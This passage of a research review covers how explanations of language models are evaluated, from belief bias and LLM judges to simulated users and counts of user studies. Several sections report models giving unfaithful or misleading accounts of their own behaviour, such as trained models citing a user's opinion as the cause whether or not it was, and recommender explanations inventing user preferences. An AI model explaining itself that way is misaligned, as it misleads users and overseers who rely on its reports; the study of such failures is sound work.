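In the first of these studies, participants also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, whatever their colour. They seem to have based their ratings partly on which words they themselves would have used to judge the review. One participant could not see why a strongly coloured full stop after "Room was amazing" would matter, and gave it a 3.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) connects such behaviour with belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The same argument about cats is just as valid, but people accept it more readily because its conclusion is true.

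Belief bias can distort the results of a simulation test. If a model usually gives the right answer, participants can predict its output by answering the question themselves, and the explanation may seem more helpful than it was. González and colleagues therefore used two models that find answers in Wikipedia passages. One usually answers correctly, and the other was trained to ignore the question's meaning and pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurs. They also tested both models on passages with an added sentence that misleads models but not people.

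Each of 123 crowd workers predicted 35 of the models' answers. They saw either no explanation or the ten words ranked most important by gradients or Integrated Gradients. The table shows how often they were right, excluding each person's first 15 questions, which counted as practice.

| Model and passage | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, normal passage | 45% | 79% | 84% |
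| Good model, misleading sentence | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Last-word model, normal passage | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Last-word model, misleading sentence | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Integrated Gradients looks slightly better in the usual kind of test, which uses a good model and normal passages, so a researcher who tested only the good model would have recommended it. But with the last-word model, where common sense doesn't help, gradients lead by 9 to 11 points.

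González and colleagues then asked 48 people to compare two models by their highlighted words and say which would perform better. Between the good model and the last-word model, participants chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with Integrated Gradients, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers replaced the last-word model with one that was weaker than the good model but still sensible, accuracy was still 85% with gradients but fell to 52% with Integrated Gradients, about the same as guessing. In half of the comments on Integrated Gradients, participants complained of irrelevant words. González and colleagues point out that these words may have influenced the model's predictions, in which case an engineer might make better use of them than a crowd worker.

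González and colleagues disagree with Hase and Bansal about how to run a prediction test. Hase and Bansal removed the explanations from the test inputs so that they could not reveal the model's output. González and colleagues think this makes the model's behaviour too hard to learn, so participants fall back on their own beliefs. They kept the explanations but limited them to ten words.

Ten words may still be too many when the answer is a short phrase. With Integrated Gradients and the good model, the share of participants who picked the correct answer rose from 46% to 88%, which suggests that the highlighting showed them where to look. The results for the last-word model may have the same cause. If so, the test partly measured whether the highlighted words contained the model's answer, which makes it a weaker measure of whether people understood how the model worked.

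### Written explanations or highlighted words

Large language models have made it easy to replace highlighting with written explanations. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared the two kinds of explanation for identifying fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake. The interviewees distrusted reviews that were very long, repeatedly urged the reader to buy or mentioned no drawbacks. The researchers put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review and used the cues to explain its decision.

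In one study, 166 online shoppers each saw six reviews. Every review came with an explanation written by ChatGPT and with words highlighted by an older method to explain a different classifier. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). Cohen's d is the average rating divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

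| Quality | Average | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Low mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

People clearly preferred the written explanations, but most of the six ratings in the table overlap. Satisfaction and understandability correlate at 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96. Five of the ratings apparently reflect one general opinion, and participants judged only mental effort separately. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and advise against reading much into the order of the qualities.

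"Decision support" is also self-reported. Participants said which explanation had helped them make a better decision, but Naveed and colleagues did not measure how good those decisions were. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred some explanations without making more accurate decisions overall.

ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not detect over-reliance. A persuasive explanation could only push participants towards the correct classification. The prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and nothing in it would make an explanation less convincing when the classification was wrong.

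Basing explanations on what people already believe adds to this risk. The interviewees' cues are not always reliable, and one interviewee said that fake reviews had turned out to be shorter and less polished than expected. Because of belief bias, an explanation that cites a familiar cue will probably convince people whether or not the cue distinguishes fake reviews from real ones. The ratings also don't show whether ChatGPT relied on the cues it mentioned. Naveed and colleagues did not evaluate faithfulness because they argued that an explanation for everyday users should above all make sense to them.

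Bansal and colleagues' design would answer the open question about decisions. Shoppers would judge a set of reviews, some of which the system gets wrong. One group would see only the system's verdict and its confidence, and the other groups would also see highlighted words or a written explanation. The researchers would then count the shoppers' correct decisions separately for reviews the system got right and reviews it got wrong.

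## LLM explanations: model judges and simulated users

People can now ask a large language model (LLM) to explain almost any answer it gives, but nobody has written a gold explanation for most of those answers. Without one, researchers cannot use F1, BLEU or BLEURT to score the model's self-explanation. Studies with people are slow, so researchers increasingly use another language model instead. This second model can act as an LLM judge, which rates explanations, or as a simulated user, which receives an explanation and tries to predict what the explained model will do next.

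### Ratings by language models

An LLM judge needs only the explanation, its context and instructions for rating it, unlike BLEURT, an earlier learned judge. In an early test, reported in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate 300 human-written explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. Of these, 100 came from e-SNLI, 100 from a set of fact-checks and 100 from a set of hateful posts.

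Crowd workers agreed so little on these ratings (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14) that the researchers instead trained research assistants, whose alpha was 0.72. The assistants took 30 hours and cost $450, while ChatGPT took two hours and cost $2.

ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the assistants' ratings (Pearson 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the dataset and the quality rated). Agreement was much weaker on exact scores. For the clarity of fact-checks, where ChatGPT did best, its F1 was 1.00 for telling high from low ratings, 0.90 for three levels and 0.58 for all seven. Calling every explanation "high" would have given an F1 of 0.91, which makes the perfect score less impressive. On the clarity of explanations of hateful posts, ChatGPT scored 0.95, slightly worse than that rule.

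Huang and colleagues also used ChatGPT to judge which of two explanations was more informative, or whether they were equal. On e-SNLI and the hateful posts, its F1 was below 0.40 even for pairs that the assistants had rated three points apart. The task was hard for people too, as the assistants' F1 across all comparisons of informativeness was only about five points higher than ChatGPT's on average.

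That version of ChatGPT dates from May 2023. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, using explanations of a program's film recommendations. A language model wrote the explanations from 18 different prompts, and 14 models, including the one that wrote them, rated them from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation." Then 216 people rated 100 of the explanations, with about 17 people rating each one.

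Larger judges tended to agree with people more than smaller ones did. The closest, a version of Grok, had an alpha of 0.45 and a Kendall's tau of 0.41 with the human ratings. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.41 means that the judge and the people put about 70 in 100 pairs in the same order. The people hardly agreed with one another. Among those who rated explanations from the same prompt, alpha was at most 0.11. The judges' ratings varied less than the people's, so a developer who relied on judges would underestimate how divided users are.

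The average ratings for the five prompts in the user study show what people and judges agreed on:

| Information in the prompt | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reader is a layperson, goal is transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Reader is a layperson, viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path the recommender followed to the film | 3.12 | 2.61 |

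People and LLM judges both ranked the last row lowest, although it is the only one based on how the recommender chose the film. People liked the explanations in the first row best, but the model that wrote them was given neither the user's history nor the recommender's path. In such cases it made up preferences for the user. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor LLMs reliably detect false content, so their agreement reflects how plausible the explanations seem. Both also rated longer and harder texts more highly.

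People and model judges differed most on the statement "The explanation would help me to identify when the recommendations are wrong." People gave it their highest average rating, 3.78, while the judges' average, over a larger set of explanations, was below 3. People's ratings of this statement also correlated much more strongly with their other ratings than the judges' did. People may have rated it based on a general impression, in which case the judges' ratings could be more accurate about the explanations but would still misrepresent what users think.

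LLM judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied whether compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely makes its self-explanations worse (*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*). The study's 48 participants found the uncompressed models' explanations more trustworthy and coherent overall. The LLM judges largely agreed with one another, but their ratings correlated weakly or negatively with the participants', and none of the correlations were statistically significant.

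Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences in quality were too subtle for the judges, which may have reacted to fluency or length instead. This would explain why ChatGPT did much better in 2024, on explanations that ranged from poor to excellent. BLEU had the same weakness in the SemEval competition. LLMs could still narrow down a large number of drafts before people evaluate the rest, as Wardatzky and colleagues propose.

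### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A simulated user has a different task from a judge. It doesn't say how good an explanation seems, but makes a prediction that researchers can check. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed the method for written explanations and called what it measures counterfactual simulatability. It works like this:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
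2. Another language model writes follow-up questions that the explanation should help with.
3. A reader who has seen the original question, the answer and the explanation predicts the model's answer to each follow-up question. If the explanation does not imply an answer, the reader leaves the question out.
4. The researchers put the follow-up questions to the model and compare its answers with the predictions.

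In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that bacon is pork, and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered no. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 will answer the follow-up question.

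The main score is

precision = correct predictions / follow-up questions with a prediction

Suppose the reader can predict an answer to five of ten follow-up questions, and GPT-4 gives the predicted answer to four of those five. The precision is then 0.8. A second score, generality, measures how varied the questions with predictions are. It equals 1 minus their average similarity to one another, which Chen and colleagues calculated in three ways, including BLEU.

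"Do Models Explain Themselves?" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. Precision, the share of predictions based on a model's explanation that matched its actual answers, was about 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training models to write explanations people like may not make them more predictable.

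Chen and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the human reader. On StrategyQA, Cohen's kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between one person and another. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the values were 0.30 and 0.27. The older GPT-3 agreed with people clearly less, with a kappa of 0.34 on StrategyQA and 0.06 on the second task.

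This is good evidence that GPT-4 could do the task these readers did, but the task was narrow. The readers had passed a test by answering at least nine of eleven questions correctly. They were told to work out what the explanation logically implied and to use their own knowledge only for what it left out. Ordinary users have no such instructions, and because of belief bias they probably often follow their own opinion instead.

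The precision score also has no baseline. A reader who knows GPT-4's answer that a BLT is hard to find might predict its answer about pork belly without any explanation. Four studies from 2026 therefore measure how much adding the explanation improves the predictions.

### People and simulators on the same questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* is the only one of the four that tested people as well as LLMs. It used StrategyQA again and compared follow-up questions written by language models with questions produced by four kinds of controlled change, such as replacing a word or adding a fact. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became a question about a sports car.

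Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without and then with its explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Two LLMs of different strength predicted the answers of GPT-4 and two other models.

| Predictor | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weaker LLM | about +31 |
| Stronger LLM | about +15 |
| People | +2 (from 61.4% to 63.4%) |

The people made 700 predictions in each round, so two points amount to about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4. The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is a warning sign of over-reliance.

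An explanation can mislead by including a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's answer. In the study's example, GPT-4 had compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and one participant's comment concluded from this that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the follow-up question.

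The LLMs' large gains may partly come from how the study counted their answers. The LLMs could decline to predict if they couldn't infer the model's answer, while people always had to guess. Without explanations, the weaker LLM was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. If the study counted declined predictions as wrong, some of the gain would come from declining less often rather than from predicting better.

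On the questions that both answered, the LLM and the people made the same prediction about 60% of the time. If yes and no were equally common, this would correspond to a kappa of about 0.2, well below the 0.49 that Chen and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if LLMs and people agree on what an explanation implies but guess differently when it doesn't imply a definite answer.

### Self-explanations that helped simulators

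In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most questions described a person's record, and the model had to predict, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. The follow-up question described another person from the same data whose record differed in at most two features. Five LLMs predicted the models' answers.

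The study reports a normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 81% with them, the gain is 11 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 37%. Dividing by the possible gain makes results easier to compare when some models are more predictable than others without explanations, but it also makes small improvements look larger. For the 18 models, NSG was between 11.0% and 36.5%, while accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

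NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve. The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer on between 6% and 15% of the follow-up questions, depending on the model.

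Mayne and colleagues then replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from averages of 30% to 36%. They see the difference as evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But about nine tenths of the benefit remained, so most of what helped the predictors was information about how a capable model would justify that answer, rather than information specific to the model they were predicting.

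*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer a follow-up question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table shows how much more often its prediction exactly matched the model's answer when it had the explanation, with ranges covering the three models.

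| Explanation | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence of the passage, in a fixed template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten by an LLM as a fluent sentence | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to +0.6 |

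Evidence rewritten to be more fluent was less useful to the predictor than the quoted sentence. People may react differently, since the online shoppers who compared the two clearly preferred written explanations to highlighted words.

The reasoning helped partly because it can contain the answer to the next question. For example, one follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Reasoning from one model also helped to predict others. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2. Much of the gain therefore comes from information about the passage, as Hong and Roth conclude.

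### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result. They had an LLM look for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real user requests, then find its cause by editing the request and observing what changed.

In one case, a model described a short program containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". The names misled the model about the range of numbers the function can produce. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the inputs were renamed "a" and "b".

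A simulator then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. The study mainly tested tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them improved the predictions. In a smaller experiment, Karvonen and colleagues asked two models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulators of different strength. The simulators predicted no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

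They also trained the two models to write reports on the causes of their behaviour, using the results of earlier investigations. These explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues think strong simulators were capable enough to act on them. Strong simulators could also predict a good deal from the conversation alone, so their accuracy may have had further to fall.

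Another of their tests shows how unreliable the trained explanations could be. Users told the model their own opinion before asking whether someone in a story had behaved badly. The smaller trained model cited the user's opinion as the reason for its verdict 84% of the time when that opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when it had made no difference.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Model's task | Predictors | Change with self-explanations |
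|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Yes/no questions | Two LLMs, 28 people | LLMs about +15 to +31 points, people +2 |
| Mayne and colleagues | Judging records and dilemmas | Five LLMs | +3.8 to +10.8 points |
| Hong and Roth | Questions about a passage | GPT-5-mini | +2.8 to +24.0 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Open-ended requests | Five LLMs | None without training, mixed with it |

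Differences in the task probably account for most of the disagreement between Mayne and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues, as the latter suggest. A patient's record has a handful of features, so an explanation that mentions age and chest pain covers much of what could change in the next record. In an open-ended conversation, almost anything could cause the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected. A model that gives sensible reasons will often be right about an ordinary diagnosis, but it is unlikely to identify the names "max" and "min" as a cause of its behaviour.

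The gain in accuracy depends on the simulator's strength as well as on the explanation. On StrategyQA, the weaker LLM gained twice as much as the stronger one, mainly because the stronger one could already predict more without explanations. The same explanation could therefore get a lower score if researchers use a better simulator.

On questions about passages, reasoning written before the answer did far better than a justification written afterwards. On StrategyQA, the two were about equal. A passage gives a model many facts to mention in its reasoning, and some of them answer other questions about the same passage. Reasoning about one of StrategyQA's yes/no questions is less likely to contain the answer to another.

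These differences make it risky to generalize about whether self-explanations help. The studies support the narrower claim that explanations improve an LLM's predictions when the explanations contain the information the follow-up question depends on.

### Good predictions without the explanation

A simulator can also predict a model's output by doing the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this with classifiers, such as one that infers people's jobs from their biographies. An LLM received examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, then predicted the classifier's output for new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the new texts, so an LLM that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

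On several datasets, the LLM scored over 70% when given only the label names, with no examples or explanations. To score that high, it must have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four LLMs and lowered them for the fourth.

Very different explanations sometimes led to the same score. When the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another gave words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence against that label. The LLM's average score was 71.2% with either method.

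An obvious remedy is to replace the labels with neutral names such as "Class 1", so that the LLM has to learn what each one means from the examples and explanations. The researchers tested this with an explanation that only states that "Class 1" is associated with "surgeon", which gives away the original label. It beat every real explanation method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such an empty explanation as a baseline in every test, testing more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several LLMs.

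González and colleagues found that people also take this shortcut, answering the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer. But the shortcut works better for an LLM, which has more knowledge than most users and may make mistakes similar to those of the model it is predicting. A test that uses an LLM can therefore underestimate how much a person would learn from an explanation. It can also overestimate this if the LLM draws conclusions from the explanation that few people would.

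### A new proxy score

Simulation accuracy is itself a proxy for an explanation's value to people. It improves on F1 and BLEU because it needs no gold explanation, depends on what the model actually does, and works even when the model's answer is wrong. Many users also want to know what a model will do next.

Some researchers now use prediction to measure faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) has an LLM predict a model's behaviour in new situations and uses the share of correct predictions as its faithfulness score. Mayne and colleagues also present NSG as a measure of faithfulness. But how much an explanation helps prediction can differ from how faithful it is. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but no person could predict anything from it. Conversely, an explanation by another model can be nearly as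 helpful for prediction as a self-explanation, even though that model had no access to the reasoning it was explaining.

Evidence that simulated users resemble real ones is limited. In these studies, researchers compared LLMs with people on StrategyQA and on predicting preferred replies. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 and trained readers drew similar conclusions from explanations. In the later StrategyQA study, LLMs gained much more than people did. We can't tell from either result how well people would predict a model's judgement of a patient's record, its answers about a passage or its reaction to an edited request. Hong and Roth describe the match between LLMs and people as an open question.

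*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who worked with an AI agent on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did. They volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and many of them rated the agent more favourably. The study did not test explanations, but simulated readers of explanations may differ from people in the same ways. If so, an explanation that works for a cooperative simulated reader may fail with an impatient person.

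Results from simulated users are more trustworthy when they reveal a contradiction than when they show a benefit. If GPT-4's explanation implies that pork is hard to find in Casablanca and GPT-4 then answers that it is not, anyone who believes the explanation will be misled, whether or not an LLM found the contradiction. A gain in an LLM's accuracy shows only that the explanation contained usable information, not that a person would find and use it.

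The answer depends partly on background knowledge. Researchers cannot use an LLM to test whether a newcomer would understand an explanation if the model already has the relevant information, such as what a dentist does or who sang for Mother Love Bone. They can prompt it to respond like a layperson, but they would need data from laypeople to check whether it does so convincingly.

An LLM also differs from a human reader in that it can process a 900-word explanation without getting tired or skipping to the end. People who received every sentence of the HotpotQA articles clearly skimmed them, and the time they spent was one of the drawbacks of a long explanation. Simulation accuracy does not account for reading time, so it may favour long explanations that users would not read.

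Trust matters because people decide whether to act on an answer and bear the consequences if it is wrong. On StrategyQA, explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy, but the LLMs' accuracy gains did not show this. A developer who saw only the simulated results would expect the explanations to help and could miss that they mainly made people more certain.

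## Literature counts: how rarely explanations are tested on people, and why

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people use or rate explanations, but these make up a small share of the literature. Estimates range from under 1% to about 20%, depending on which papers are included and who counts them. Most of the counts cover all of explainable AI, including explanations of image classifiers and of predictions from tables as well as NLP.

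### A search of 18,254 papers

The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a librarian designing a search of Scopus, a database of scientific papers and preprints. The count had four steps:

1. A first search found 18,254 papers with "XAI" or a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract.
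2. A second search kept the 253 papers that also had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" there.
3. Three researchers scored each of the 253 papers, and the team set 16 aside as off topic.
4. Of the other 237, 128 had tested an explanation method with people.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, they had expected 30% or 40%.

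The 0.7% is a minimum, because the team never read the other 18,001 papers and counted them all as having no test with people. The second search matches "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not before "study". It therefore misses abstracts that report a "user study", the usual name for such an experiment, unless they also contain one of the other phrases. It also misses papers that mention only "participants" and papers that describe their experiment only in the main text.

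Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include a test with people. Another collection suggests that the error could be large. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as the Scopus search found. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), however, selected only 97 core papers from five years.

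Suh and colleagues' data do not support their claim that, among papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 in 1,000 test their explanations with people. They found all 128 papers with such a test among the papers that do mention humans, and did not check the rest.

The total of 18,254 has problems too. It includes papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which experts can check directly without a user study. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this but think such papers are a small minority. The total also leaves out a lot of NLP, because a paper about "rationales" or "natural language explanations" counts only if its title or abstract also uses a phrase like "explainable AI". The 0.7% is therefore not an estimate for research that uses BLEU and F1.

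The result for the 237 papers the team did read is more reliable. Each had a phrase about human involvement in its title or abstract, but 109 (46%) did not test their method with people. Some of these compared their method's output with human annotations, as F1 and BLEU do, but Suh and colleagues do not count this as a test with people.

### Counts at individual conferences

Counts based on the text of each paper give higher figures. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Meike Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five papers evaluated explanations with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing.

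Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes/no questions about each of 617 papers from machine learning conferences held between 2023 and 2025. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new explanation method and 56% tested faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study.

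The researchers checked Gemini by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 88%. Since there were 20 different questions, probably only one or two of the 25 were about user studies, so this check barely tests the 11% figure. Because user studies are rare, a few false positives could inflate the count. If Gemini wrongly reported a user study in 3% of the papers without one, about a quarter of the user studies it reported would be errors.

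The same paper has a separate count for NLP, based on the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the field's main conferences. Gemini found user studies in 19.6% of the relevant papers, almost twice the share at the machine learning conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the number of relevant papers as 108, but no whole number out of 108 rounds to 19.6%. Nearly all their percentages for ACL fit a total of 56, so the figure probably means 11 papers out of 56. If three fewer papers had included user studies, the share would have been 14%.

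| Papers | Who read them | Share that tested explanations with people |
|---|---|---|
| 18,254 on explainable AI | Researchers, but only 253 papers | 0.7% |
| 237 of these with a phrase about human involvement | Researchers | 54% |
| 300 from leading AI conferences | Researchers | About 20% |
| 617 from machine learning conferences | Language model | 11% |
| Probably 56 from ACL 2025 | Language model | 20% |

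User studies therefore seem more common in NLP than in machine learning generally, but most NLP papers on explanations still don't include one. The share that simulated a user study was also higher at ACL, at 14% compared with 4%. The percentages don't separate studies of perceived utility from studies of actual utility, so a paper in which three people rated explanations for fluency counts the same as one in which a hundred doctors used them to make diagnoses.

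### Borrowed scores in recent surveys

Newcomers learn how to evaluate explanations from surveys, and recent surveys still recommend borrowed scores. *Towards Transparent AI* describes three ways to measure plausibility, none of which involves asking people about the system's explanation. One is ERASER's comparison with human rationales, which uses intersection-over-union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Another is token F1, calculated against the best-matching gold rationale when there are several.

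The third is a grammar test. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys". If a model correctly predicts "are", the explanation passes when it gives "keys" more importance than "cabinet". If the model wrongly predicts "is", the explanation passes when it gives "cabinet" more importance, on the assumption that this word misled the model. That assumption may be sensible, but the test doesn't measure what people find convincing.

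*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also lists accuracy, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve as ways to measure the plausibility of highlighted words. It warns that these metrics may not suit free-text explanations, because there is often no gold explanation to compare them with. It suggests instead testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour.

Current research follows the same pattern. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, part of the University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, presents a method for making free-text explanations more faithful. It estimates their plausibility from their similarity to the gold explanations, using BLEU, BERTScore and four similar metrics. On e-SNLI, one version of the method raises BLEU from 15.4 to 16.4 and BERTScore from 0.894 to 0.908.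 Crowd workers did not reliably notice a lead of ten BLEU points on the same dataset, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that people would find the explanations more plausible.

The thesis supplements these scores with other evaluations. It distinguishes plausibility, faithfulness and utility, and separately tests faithfulness, which the method mainly aims to improve. People also rated some of the explanations, but their ratings are in an appendix, while the BLEU and BERTScore results are in the main results table. Another chapter reports a user study of fact-checking, in which people generally considered the original evidence the most reliable source for checking a model's verdict.

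Researchers have also developed many automatic scores specifically for explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use such scores and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Earlier reviews had each listed between 10 and 90 scores. The groups cover seven qualities, including plausibility, fidelity to the model, brevity and the time needed to compute the explanation. The review shows that a researcher who wants to avoid a user study has plenty of alternatives, and could choose those on which a new method happens to do well. Its size does not show how rare user studies are, because it deliberately leaves out evaluation with people.

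### Why researchers rely on these scores

Researchers most often give cost and time as reasons for not testing explanations on people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that human evaluation is expensive, so researchers often use it only to check the quality of a small subset of explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues list savings in time and money among the advantages of automatic scores. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers are put off user studies because they are expensive and slow, but they call this explanation anecdotal.

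A good user study is expensive because it needs many participants. Suppose people judge a system's answers correctly 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to test whether a new kind of explanation raises this to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold, the study needs about 1,250 judgements with each kind of explanation. If each person makes 25 judgements, that is 50 people per group, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Comparing ten systems would take at least 500 people. An eleventh system would need another group, and ideally a repeat of one of the old conditions to check that the new participants are comparable to the earlier ones.

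Automatic scores are also useful during training, when developers save several versions of a model and have to pick one. The Copenhagen thesis tests its model after each pass through the training data and keeps the version with the highest BLEU. Running a user study after every pass would be impractical. The drawback is that BLEU then influences which system people see, even if the final evaluation involves people.

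Some researchers prefer automatic scores because they consider them more objective. *Towards Transparent AI* cites the argument that leaving people out keeps the evaluation focused on the model's decision process and reduces human bias. Others see no need for a test at all. Among the papers without one, Suh and colleagues found some that called their method explainable by design and many others that implied its explanations were obviously understandable, for instance because they were short or in ordinary language.

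Two further reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The first is that automatic scores are easier to compare across papers. A new system's supporting-fact F1 can be listed beside older results, whereas percentages from two user studies may differ because of the participants, the questions or how the researchers counted votes. Dembinsky and colleagues name comparison between explanations as a central motive for developing common evaluation standards, but a given researcher may use BLEU for other reasons.

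The other reason is habit. Benchmarks such as HotpotQA come with gold explanations and a scoring program, so calculating F1 takes almost no extra work, and reviewers may expect to see it. Several systems for building entailment trees inherited the BLEURT threshold of 0.28 in this way. Habit would also explain why researchers kept using BLEU after the e-SNLI paper itself found it unreliable.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. They asked how participants had checked whether the explanations were correct, and allowed several answers:

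| Check | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| A quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| User study | 11.8% |
| No check, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
| No check, and unsure whether they were correct | 8.8% |

Only four of the 34 respondents had run a user study, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. The survey does not establish this, since it covered what people did and not why they avoided the alternatives. It does suggest that uncertainty about what to measure is a problem, in addition to cost.

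Suh and colleagues reject difficulty as an excuse for not testing explanations on people. They point out that the datasets used to measure accuracy also took a long time to collect and contain human biases, yet researchers use them anyway. They compare untested explanations to a drug sold without clinical trials because it worked in mice. The comparison is fair for a system that advises doctors, but a simpler test may be enough for one that recommends films.

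### Problems with existing user studies

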